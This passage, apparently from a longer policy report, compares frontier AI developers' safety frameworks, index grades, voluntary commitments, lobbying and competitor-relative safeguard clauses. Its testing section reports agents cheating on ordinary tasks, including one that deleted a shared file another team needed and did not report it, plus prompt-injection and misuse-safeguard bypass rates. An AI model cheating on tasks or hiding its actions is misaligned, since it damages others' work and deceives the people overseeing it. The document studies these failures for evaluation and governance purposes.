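| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | no framework | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | no framework | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | no framework | 0.47 | F | D |
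| Mistral | no framework | 0.33 | F | not graded |

The top three companies average 2.32, the other six 0.75, and all nine 1.27. If Anthropic improved by 0.9 points, most of the way from a C+ to an A-, the overall average would rise by only 0.1 and the lowest score would still be 0.33. If those 0.9 points were split among the three lowest-scoring companies instead, the average would rise by the same amount, but the lowest score would more than double, to 0.78. Bringing all six companies outside the top three up to a C would take about 7.5 points and raise the average by 0.83. These calculations simplify by treating every grade step as equally large, but they show why an average is a poor measure of progress on adoption. Anyone tracking adoption should report the lowest score and the number of companies below a chosen level.

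The index gives little sign that the leading companies are getting others to improve. Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, four fell, three stayed the same and only Meta rose. Anthropic also led with a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), so the top grade has not changed in a year. Small changes in grades are weak evidence, though, because the latest edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, the panel gained a member, and reviewers may expect more of companies as their models become more capable. The gap between the top three and the rest is too large to be explained by these changes in the assessment.

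The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral observer. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, also organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence. Readers who do not share its views can leave out the area it calls existential safety, where no company gets more than a D+, and the top four companies will stay in the same order.

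A bigger problem is that the index depends on what companies disclose. Only five of the nine answered the survey. The institute cannot verify their claims or reliably separate poor practice from poor disclosure, and it does not score the security of model weights because companies reveal so little about it. The index's section on frameworks also uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence, so the two sets of scores partly match by design. They still differ on Meta and Google DeepMind. Meta's framework scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind's and describes possible attacks in more detail, but Google DeepMind does much better on the broader index.

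### Comparing promises with public conduct

A company's pledges allow a more direct check, because researchers can compare them with what the company later did. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored all sixteen companies, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

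Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83.3%, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13.3%, with an average of 53%. SaferAI gave OpenAI 33%, but the two scores are compatible because they use different standards. Wang and colleagues gave full credit for public evidence that met a minimum, while SaferAI compared developers' promises with the practice of mature industries.

The results fit the idea that companies do what customers reward. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which customers want to know. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk in the commitments. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

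Wang and colleagues also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. This gap does not show that membership improves conduct, because the members include most of the largest developers, while several of the other companies mainly build on models made elsewhere.

Yes-or-no scoring can make a company look better or worse than it is. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, several of them because they make no models that generate either. A zero for security may mean that a company has weak defences or that it sensibly keeps them secret. A scoring sheet should therefore include "not applicable" and "not disclosed" as well as yes and no. It should also show how many answers are "not disclosed", since outsiders cannot judge that part of a company's conduct.

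### Testing the models themselves

Outsiders can test a model that is on sale without the company's cooperation. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, publishes results from 17 sets of tests, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes that set, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

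OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Even 0.8% is not negligible. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan recommends aiming for very close to 0%, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work.

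Google DeepMind's results show why one score per company is not enough. Its newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer can follow good practices for its best model and still sell another that behaves badly. If one bad model is enough to cause the harm in question, evaluators should measure the worst model on sale.

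Rankings also change with the hazard. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. Two Gemini 4 models did best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. An open-weight NVIDIA model did worst, at 94.3%.

Tests of misuse safeguards measure the weakest-link risks more directly. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards against biological misuse at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. Those are few attempts for a determined attacker, but getting past a safeguard does not mean that the answer is good enough to build a weapon. Filters that detect repeated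 attempts and close accounts could also stop an attacker before then.

FAR.AI, another organisation that tests AI security, measures safeguards by what it would cost to defeat them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models under identical conditions, and *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a hundredfold difference between them.

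The exact rates depend heavily on the test. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its own measure of cheating a few weeks before Gray Swan. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39%, while Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75% and Grok 78%. Claude cheated much less than Grok in both tests, but neither test measures how often either would cheat for a particular customer.

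Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the industry it tests. It has tested models for developers before release, and it built 12 new benchmarks with NVIDIA. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and NVIDIA's poor results suggest the partnership did not lead to favorable scoring. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also harder for others to check its results.

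### Checking what happens inside a company

Neither tests of released models nor a company's framework can show how the company protects its weights, what its unreleased models can do or whether managers overruled a safety team. A company may also break the commitments in its framework. For example, xAI promised to share evaluation results but, as Stelling and colleagues note, released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them.

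That case was easy to check because the promise was specific, the release had a date, and the missing document should have been public. Outsiders can check other promises the same way, by asking what event should have triggered the promise, whether that event happened, and what evidence the company should then have produced. They usually can't check promises about internal conduct this way, because the evidence is not public.

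An audit can fill some of that gap, depending on what the auditor is allowed to examine. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. Reviewers could confirm that Anthropic ran every test on schedule without assessing whether the tests were any good. G42 promises outside advice on its safeguards and annual external audits of compliance with its framework. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

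Outside testing before release can give evaluators better access than the public gets, but the company often controls what they may publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for one developer's model, including METR and government institutes in the United States and Britain. The testers could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) describes external reviews across the industry as "far from independent". Government testers may have less to lose by reporting bad results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on its tests of frontier systems since November 2023, but it presents industry-wide trends, which do not help anyone judge a particular company.

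Developers often continue training a model after the first tests, so a clean result may describe a version that nobody will use. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) therefore records whether the final tests used the same version the company released. A buyer or regulator can ask a developer about this without any technical knowledge.

Incident reports show failures that tests missed, such as a safeguard that broke in real use. But a company that monitors its users closely will find more misuse than one that does not, so ranking companies by the number of incidents they report would reward those that monitor less. It is more useful to compare how quickly companies noticed similar incidents, whom they told and what they changed afterward.

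Whistleblowers can reveal things that no document or test would, such as a company shortening its tests to meet a launch date. They are most useful on security, internal use of models and management decisions, where the other methods are weakest. Their accounts are selective and hard to confirm, and a lack of reports proves little if employees are afraid to speak. In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its whistleblowing policy. A written policy is not enough on its own. The Future of Life Institute rates the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable but says the company undermines it by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism.

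### What "adequate" means when the leader gets a C+

These measurements make it fairly easy to tell which developers are behind, but much harder to tell which are doing enough. Most of the nine companies in the index would improve greatly by copying Anthropic, but they would still get only a C+. The institute's reviewers said the industry, including Anthropic, was making "entirely inadequate" efforts to prepare for AI that escapes human control.

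The peer ceiling is a more demanding but still realistic target, because a company cannot easily claim that a promise is impossible when a competitor has already made it. But a framework at the ceiling would score only 54% and would be weakest in risk analysis, where methods may not exist yet. Nobody has shown how much less likely a catastrophe would be at 54% than at 18%.

The best definition of adequate practices would be those that keep the chance of severe harm below a stated limit. Aviation and nuclear power have such limits. No AI developer has stated one that outsiders could verify, and current tests cannot give a reliable probability of severe harm. Any minimum standard written today therefore has to require particular practices and test results instead.

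Such a standard should set a separate requirement for each practice that matters instead of using an average. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety, and openness about a model's instructions does nothing to stop someone from stealing its weights. The requirements should also depend on what the model can do. A developer whose model could help a novice make a biological weapon might have to show that outside testers rarely get past its safeguards and that its weights are secure. If a model lacks that ability, its developer would only have to show the lack with good tests. An F for Mistral may therefore indicate less danger than a C for a company with a much more capable model. The leading developers could also fail some of these requirements, most likely the one on weight security, where RAND thinks the highest standard is not yet possible.

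## How developers avoid safety standards

A standard with separate requirements for each practice has no effect on a developer that doesn't adopt it. Developers have avoided standards by not agreeing to them, writing weak versions of their own, releasing models before the paperwork was ready, and lobbying while legislators were still debating. The companies with the best safety scores have done some of these things too.

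### Refusing to sign, or signing only part

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of rules on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

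Refusing to sign the EU code of practice did not exempt Meta from the Act. According to TechInformed, a company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets its obligations. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. That difference mattered little at first, because the rules became enforceable only on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Meta mainly avoided a public standard that outsiders could judge it by. They know what signatories have agreed to do, but they may never see the alternative that Meta offers to regulators.

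Meta does sign codes that suit it. In July 2026 it agreed to a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026) says in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that this fits work Meta has been doing since February 2024. A company gives up little by promising what it already does, so the number of codes it has signed is a poor measure of its caution.

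xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the rest of the general-purpose code "overreach". For catastrophic risks this is the chapter that matters most, so xAI's partial signature commits it to more than Meta's refusal does. The parts it rejected cover copyright and transparency, and xAI has fought disclosure in court as well. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes its lawsuit against a law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law would expose trade secrets and force it to speak.

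The leading companies used neither of these routes. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral as signatories of the whole Code. No Chinese developer signed any of it.

### Publishing no framework

Signing a safety commitment can be weak evidence of what a developer does in practice. Mistral signed the full EU Code and the Seoul pledge, yet it is one of the four companies in the index, along with Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, that still had no published framework in mid-2026.

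According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and argues that some large companies exaggerate the risks to win regulation that would shut out smaller competitors. The three Chinese companies have instead signed a set of Chinese industry commitments, which ask them to define risk baselines and manage risk throughout a model's life. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed such signatures as "generic and used only as a reference". The reviewers also called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity".

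### Promises that bind a company to little

A company can publish a safety framework and still leave itself free to do almost anything. xAI's first draft, in February 2025, applied only to "future models not currently in development" (xAI, 2025), so it covered no model that existed. xAI promised an update within three months, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, by the AI company safety watchdog AI Lab Watch, points out that it took six.

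Both Meta and xAI rewrote their frameworks in 2026, and both removed their most definite promises.

| | Wording in 2025 | Wording in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Meta, High risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| xAI, restricted biology and chemistry questions | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 | No number; risk must be "acceptable" |
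| xAI, test of honesty under pressure | Model is dishonest less than 1 time in 2 | No number; risk must be "acceptable" |

The change at Meta is smaller than the headings suggest. The old framework (Meta, 2025) already allowed the company to resume development once it had found adequate safeguards. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lets Meta continue developing a Critical model only if its safeguards work and catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Read strictly, this means Meta must still halt development until the safeguards are ready. Meta also widened the Critical level to include models that could contribute to a catastrophe while still in development.

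Meta decides for itself what is acceptable. Its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk assign the risk level, and either can approve deployment. At the Critical level, Meta promises to protect a model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a condition it kept from the old version of its policy. The company defends this flexibility by saying that its understanding of the technology will improve.

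xAI's old limits were weak. AI Lab Watch called it "crazy" to treat a model that lies almost half the time under pressure as an acceptable risk. If a model had an independent 5% chance of answering each restricted question, a user who asked 14 of them would have about even odds of getting at least one answer. However, xAI (2025) could at least have failed to meet these limits, and a tester with access to the questions could have shown it.

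In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises to proceed only if risks are "acceptable", without defining the word. If a running system makes harm materially more likely, xAI "may" shut it down and "may" review the incident afterwards. However, the new version adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks and state-sponsored attackers to the list of threats. xAI says that it is hard to anticipate every use of a model and that it expects to change its approach as it learns.

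California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow their own safety policies. This makes it riskier for companies to break their promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. xAI dropped the numbers from its safety policy a few months after the law took effect, though the timing does not prove that the law was the reason.

Leading companies keep similar discretion. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the company told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written requirement to report serious incidents to any outside body. Google DeepMind only "aims" to tell governments if one of its models poses a serious risk that the company has not controlled. The institute could not establish who at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment without its executives' agreement.

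### Releasing a model before its safety report

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a safety report (Fortune, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a model card until 20 August, the same day it published its revised framework. The Information reported that xAI broke that framework almost immediately by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and credited AI Lab Watch with spotting the violation.

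Google and OpenAI have done much the same. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but called the release experimental and didn't publish the model card until the next month. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. In both cases, whether the company owed the public a report depended on how the company labelled its own model. A standard can prevent this by requiring the report on the day people outside the company can first use a model, whatever the company calls the release. Meta's new promise would not meet that requirement, because it commits the company only to publish a report "in a timely manner".

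### Using a model internally first

A rule that applies only at release does not cover the weeks or months when only employees use a model. During that time, a thief could copy the model's weights, or the model could sabotage the company's work. The model could also speed up the development of a more capable one before anyone outside the company has examined the first.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that outside testing of its flagship model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". None of the other eight companies disclosed whether they completed outside testing before or after broad internal use. Some of them may follow the same order as OpenAI, so its answer is better evidence of a gap in the rules than of unusually bad practice at OpenAI.

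Google DeepMind applies its safeguards against misuse only to external deployment. This is reasonable for a risk such as bioterrorism, because the company knows its own staff and can monitor them. Its safeguards against misalignment and automated AI research also cover high-risk internal use. Meta now promises to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use regularly and to give authorities a summary "as appropriate". xAI promises to finish its evaluations before "wider deployment" but does not say how many people can use a model before then.

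### Lobbying against the rule

Developers can try to stop safety bills from becoming law. In 2024 Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and incident reporting. The companies argued that it would hinder innovation, and the governor vetoed it. Trade associations can also oppose bills on developers' behalf. In 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits.

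OpenAI's record on regulation is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, but a year earlier OpenAI had asked for federal law to override state AI laws. Its co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $125 million to oppose "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

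A developer can oppose a bill without trying to avoid safety standards. Complying with fifty different state laws would be a real burden, and Anthropic objected to parts of SB 1047 before its chief executive gave the bill cautious support. The test is whether the company backs an alternative that is at least as strong. A company that wants to override state laws before any federal standard exists fails this test, because developers would then have no rule to follow.

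### Four reasons a developer stays behind

Developers may avoid the same safety standard for different reasons. A developer may lack the money or knowledge to do better, may not believe in the risk, may fear losing ground to competitors, or may face no consequence for doing nothing. The company's own explanation is weak evidence, since it is easier to say in public that "this rule would hinder innovation" than to admit any of these reasons. It is more useful to observe how the developer behaves when one of these conditions changes and the others stay the same.

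| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks means or knowledge | Adopts a practice soon after someone offers help | Templates, shared tests, outside experts |
| Does not believe in the risk | Works on everyday harms but not on catastrophic ones, even when help is free | Evidence from its own models, or a rule that does not depend on belief |
| Fears losing ground | Supports rules that bind everyone but will not act first | A common rule or agreement that others can verify |
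| Faces no consequence | Skips cheap steps it has promised, and acts when a penalty is near | Fines, or loss of access to customers |

A frontier developer without a safety framework can no longer plausibly blame a lack of resources. METR (2025) offers a free template with sample wording, based mainly on the EU Code, and any company that has trained a frontier model can afford to fill it in. Carrying out even this basic framework would require testers and security staff, and METR does not believe that following it would reduce risks to an acceptable level. Lack of knowledge better explains why a developer hasn't tested for unfamiliar risks, since no company does such tests well.

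Mistral is the clearest example of a developer that doubts the extreme risks. Its chief executive has said for years that the evidence for them is thin, and more templates would not change his mind. A regulator could still require Mistral to test for those risks, and Mistral showed by signing the EU Code that it will sign up to rules it considers imperfect.

Fear of losing ground affects the leading developers too. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if their main competitors stopped as well. A company might say this because it worries about the risk but does not want to act alone, or because it wants to sound responsible and expects the condition never to be met. A concrete proposal for verifying a pause would help distinguish these motives, since only a company with the first would have reason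 to welcome it.

The last cause is that a promise is easy to ignore when there is no penalty for breaking it. Five companies, including Meta and xAI, published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. In September 2026 the US government reached an agreement with AI companies. It leaves enforcement to the companies, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

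### Why xAI and DeepSeek need different remedies

xAI can afford to train frontier models and has written several frameworks, so it does not lack the means. Disbelief does not fit either. Elon Musk, who runs the company, put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20% in 2024 and told a jury in 2026 that it "could kill us all". He also supported SB 1047, which would have bound his competitors as well as xAI.

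The remaining explanations are competition and the lack of consequences. Competition could explain why a company that is trying to catch up would skip months of testing. But if xAI had already tested Grok 4, competition doesn't explain well why it released the model without a model card, because writing up the results takes little work and would help competitors very little. The likelier reason is that nobody would penalise xAI for leaving it out. Specific duties with deadlines and fines would do more to change xAI's behaviour than further warnings about the risk. For expensive safeguards, xAI may also need assurance that its competitors have to pay for them.

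DeepSeek's reasons are harder to determine because it says so little. Its chief executive rarely speaks in public, and the Chinese government has reportedly told the company not to talk to the media without approval. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that its leaders dismiss the risk. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, has warned publicly that AI could have dangerous effects on society, though he was mostly talking about jobs.

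DeepSeek takes part in the standards that its own government cares about. It helped draft a voluntary national standard on generative AI security, which does not cover frontier risks, and Chinese law requires it to remove unlawful content and report incidents. The most likely reason DeepSeek has no frontier safety framework is that no authority with power over it has asked for one. A Chinese requirement to publish a framework would test this. If DeepSeek complied within months, neither disbelief nor lack of means would have been the main obstacle. If it published a framework but ran few of the tests, it might also need technical help. A Californian fine might work on xAI but would probably have little effect on DeepSeek.

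### Why Meta improved

Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But Meta's own grade also rose, and it changed its practices. In its April 2026 framework, Meta added loss of control to the risks it covers and promised a safety report for each major release and a public description of how it wants its models to behave.

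New leadership is one likely reason. Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta in 2025 and became its chief AI officer, had already warned that superintelligence could help people engineer bioweapons. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic of such risks, left that November. The law is another likely reason, since Meta published the framework after SB 53 took effect and four months before the EU could enforce its rules. Customers may also matter. Wang has argued that people will not trust Meta with a personal AI that knows them intimately unless the company acts responsibly, which is the reasoning behind the race to the top.

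The legal deadlines cannot fully explain Meta's improvement, because xAI faced the same ones and its grade fell. A leader's belief in the risk cannot fully explain it either, since Musk professes that belief too. One difference is that Meta made a named director responsible for risk assessments and safety reports, while the institute's reviewers found no defined decision-maker at xAI. That comparison is slightly unfair to xAI, because the institute scored it on its August 2025 framework, which xAI had since replaced. Meta's improvement may not last after Wang leaves if it depends mainly on him, whereas a legal duty to publish the reports would also bind his successor.

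## How one careless developer weakens the commitments of others

A company's safety promises can weaken even if its leaders stay the same, because several safety frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. The justification depends on the difference between marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, and absolute risk, which is the total. Suppose one company sells a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, and this raises the chance of a successful attack to 10% a year. If a second company then removes its own filters and the chance rises to 10.5%, that is the absolute risk, but the marginal risk from the second company's decision is only half a percentage point.

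Marginal risk is easier to estimate than absolute risk, but the estimate depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes four baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline when it decides whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Two equally dangerous models both count as dangerous against that baseline. If the baseline is instead whatever competitors already sell, every equally dangerous model after the first appears to add almost no risk.

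Other industries rarely use competitors this way. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but to stop them from being more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### Clauses that let a company relax

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework referred to competitors' models in this way, some only by implication. The table shows how the clauses changed at the three leading companies.

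| | What the company may do | Conditions it sets itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency" | Consult government authorities |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Admit the overall risk, press the US government to act, stay more careful than the other developer |
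| Anthropic, February 2026 | Withhold its strongest safeguards unless it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful too | Publish its reasoning |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | No clause | |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust safeguards if another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable ones | Confirm the facts, add no meaningful risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer |
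| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | No clause | |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Make adoption of its protocols depend on whether others adopt similar ones | None in the clause |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security | None in the clause |

Anthropic's first clause on reckless competitors let it loosen its own safety commitments only in an extreme case. Another developer had to be so reckless that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI had to be able to help stop it. A year later, the clause applied even if a competitor was only approaching one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

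OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the most demanding conditions, but these four conditions may constrain OpenAI less than they appear to. They do not apply when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and that judgement also takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models. The clause also covers the Critical level, at which OpenAI would otherwise have to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

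Google DeepMind dropped its broadest wording in September 2025, though it still says some safeguards have much less social value if other developers do not use them. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, adds a new kind of capability level (Google DeepMind 2025, later updated). OpenAI's clause dates from the April 2025 version of its framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for legal compliance but kept the older one as its foundation (OpenAI 2026). In August, it said it would revise the older framework.

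Under Meta's 2025 framework, which the company has since replaced, a model reached the Critical level only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this rule meant that two equally dangerous models from different companies could both have fallen short of the Critical level, because an attacker who lost access to one could have used the other.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

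Before 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that commitment.

Anthropic argues that total risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic concedes this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

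For this reason, Anthropic's policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. The two differ little for a model that could help people with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic promises to maintain at least its current protections, called ASL-3, which include filters, access controls and security measures, and it expects to meet its recommendation to the industry. The gap is much wider for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including top-tier states and the developer's own chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal AI development and published risk reports, but it does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

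The older policy's promises were already conditional because it had the escape clause of 2024. Williams and Freund, in the GovAI commentary *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, write that Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors did less. Now it starts from a lower level and will raise it only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

This also changes what happens when nobody knows how careful a competitor is. Under the old policy, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only if it had reason to think a competitor was careless. Under the new one, its promise applies only if it has evidence that its competitors are careful, so without that evidence Anthropic is not bound by the promise.

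### When Anthropic promises to delay

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (July 2026), contains three commitments that depend on what other developers do. Two of them can require a delay, but only for "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

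- If Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction. It will delay as needed until it does.
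- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if even one careless competitor is near the frontier, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all competitors can make strong safety arguments. The other competitors cannot change this by becoming more careful.

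| Competitors close to a highly capable model | Does a promise to delay apply? |
|---|---|
| None, on clear evidence | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| Four, all with strong safety arguments that Anthropic can check | Yes, until Anthropic matches them |
| Three careful and one careless | No |
| Four careful, but one discloses nothing | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell whether anyone is close | No |

A secretive developer can therefore have the same effect as a careless one. The promise to match competitors is also less likely to apply when there are more of them. If each competitor independently had an 80% chance of being careful and able to prove it, the chance that all of them were would be 64% with two competitors and 41% with four.

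The promise that applies when Anthropic leads also has a limit. A delay uses up the lead, and the promise ends when the lead does. If the closest competitor is four months behind, Anthropic has promised a delay of about four months at most, even if the safety work needs a year. Only the commitment to copy better safeguards still holds when a competitor is careless, because it depends on the best developer rather than the worst. That commitment turns the race to the top into a rule, but it does not include a promise to wait until the safeguards have been copied.

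Anthropic may still pause when neither promise applies. Since version 3.1, in April 2026, Appendix A has included a statement that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases to make its models safer. This makes clear that Anthropic has not ruled out pausing even if other developers do not. But outsiders could not show that Anthropic had broken a promise to consider pausing.

If Anthropic judges the industry's absolute risk to be high but justifies going ahead partly by its own small marginal contribution, it must publish how it compares with its competitors, what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These rules make the reasoning visible, but the company still decides whether to go ahead.

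### What a company would have to know about its rival

Four months before Anthropic's rewrite, Williams and colleagues published their critique of the claim that lowering safeguards to a careless competitor's level adds little risk. A company that relies on this claim would have to establish three things.

Before relaxing its safeguards in response to a competitor, a company would first need to know that the competitor's model has passed the relevant capability threshold. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 protections because it could not yet tell whether the model needed them. Judging a competitor's model is harder, since the evidence may consist of a press release and test scores from a different method. If the company overestimates the other model, it will relax its safeguards in response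 to a danger that does not exist.

The company would also need to know that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. This is hard to judge because some safeguards are secret, and others work differently but achieve the same result. Public testing has made it somewhat easier since Williams and colleagues wrote. Gray Swan's tracker now compares how often attackers get past the filters on many models, so a company could check that part of its claim. The company still could not see how well the competitor protects its weights or how quickly it closes suspicious accounts.

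Finally, the company would need to show that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. That requires a threshold, but neither OpenAI's term "meaningfully" nor Anthropic's earlier term "small" is defined with a number. Competitive pressure also biases the judgment, because a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to conclude that its rival is reckless and that its own contribution to the risk is small.

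### When matching a careless rival adds risk

Even perfect information about the competitor would not answer the question, because the total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues name three such conditions for misuse.

Attackers can use a riskier model only if they know about it. A terrorist may not have heard that a less famous model will answer questions that the well-known ones refuse, so removing the filters from a well-known model could give those answers to people who would never have found the less famous one.

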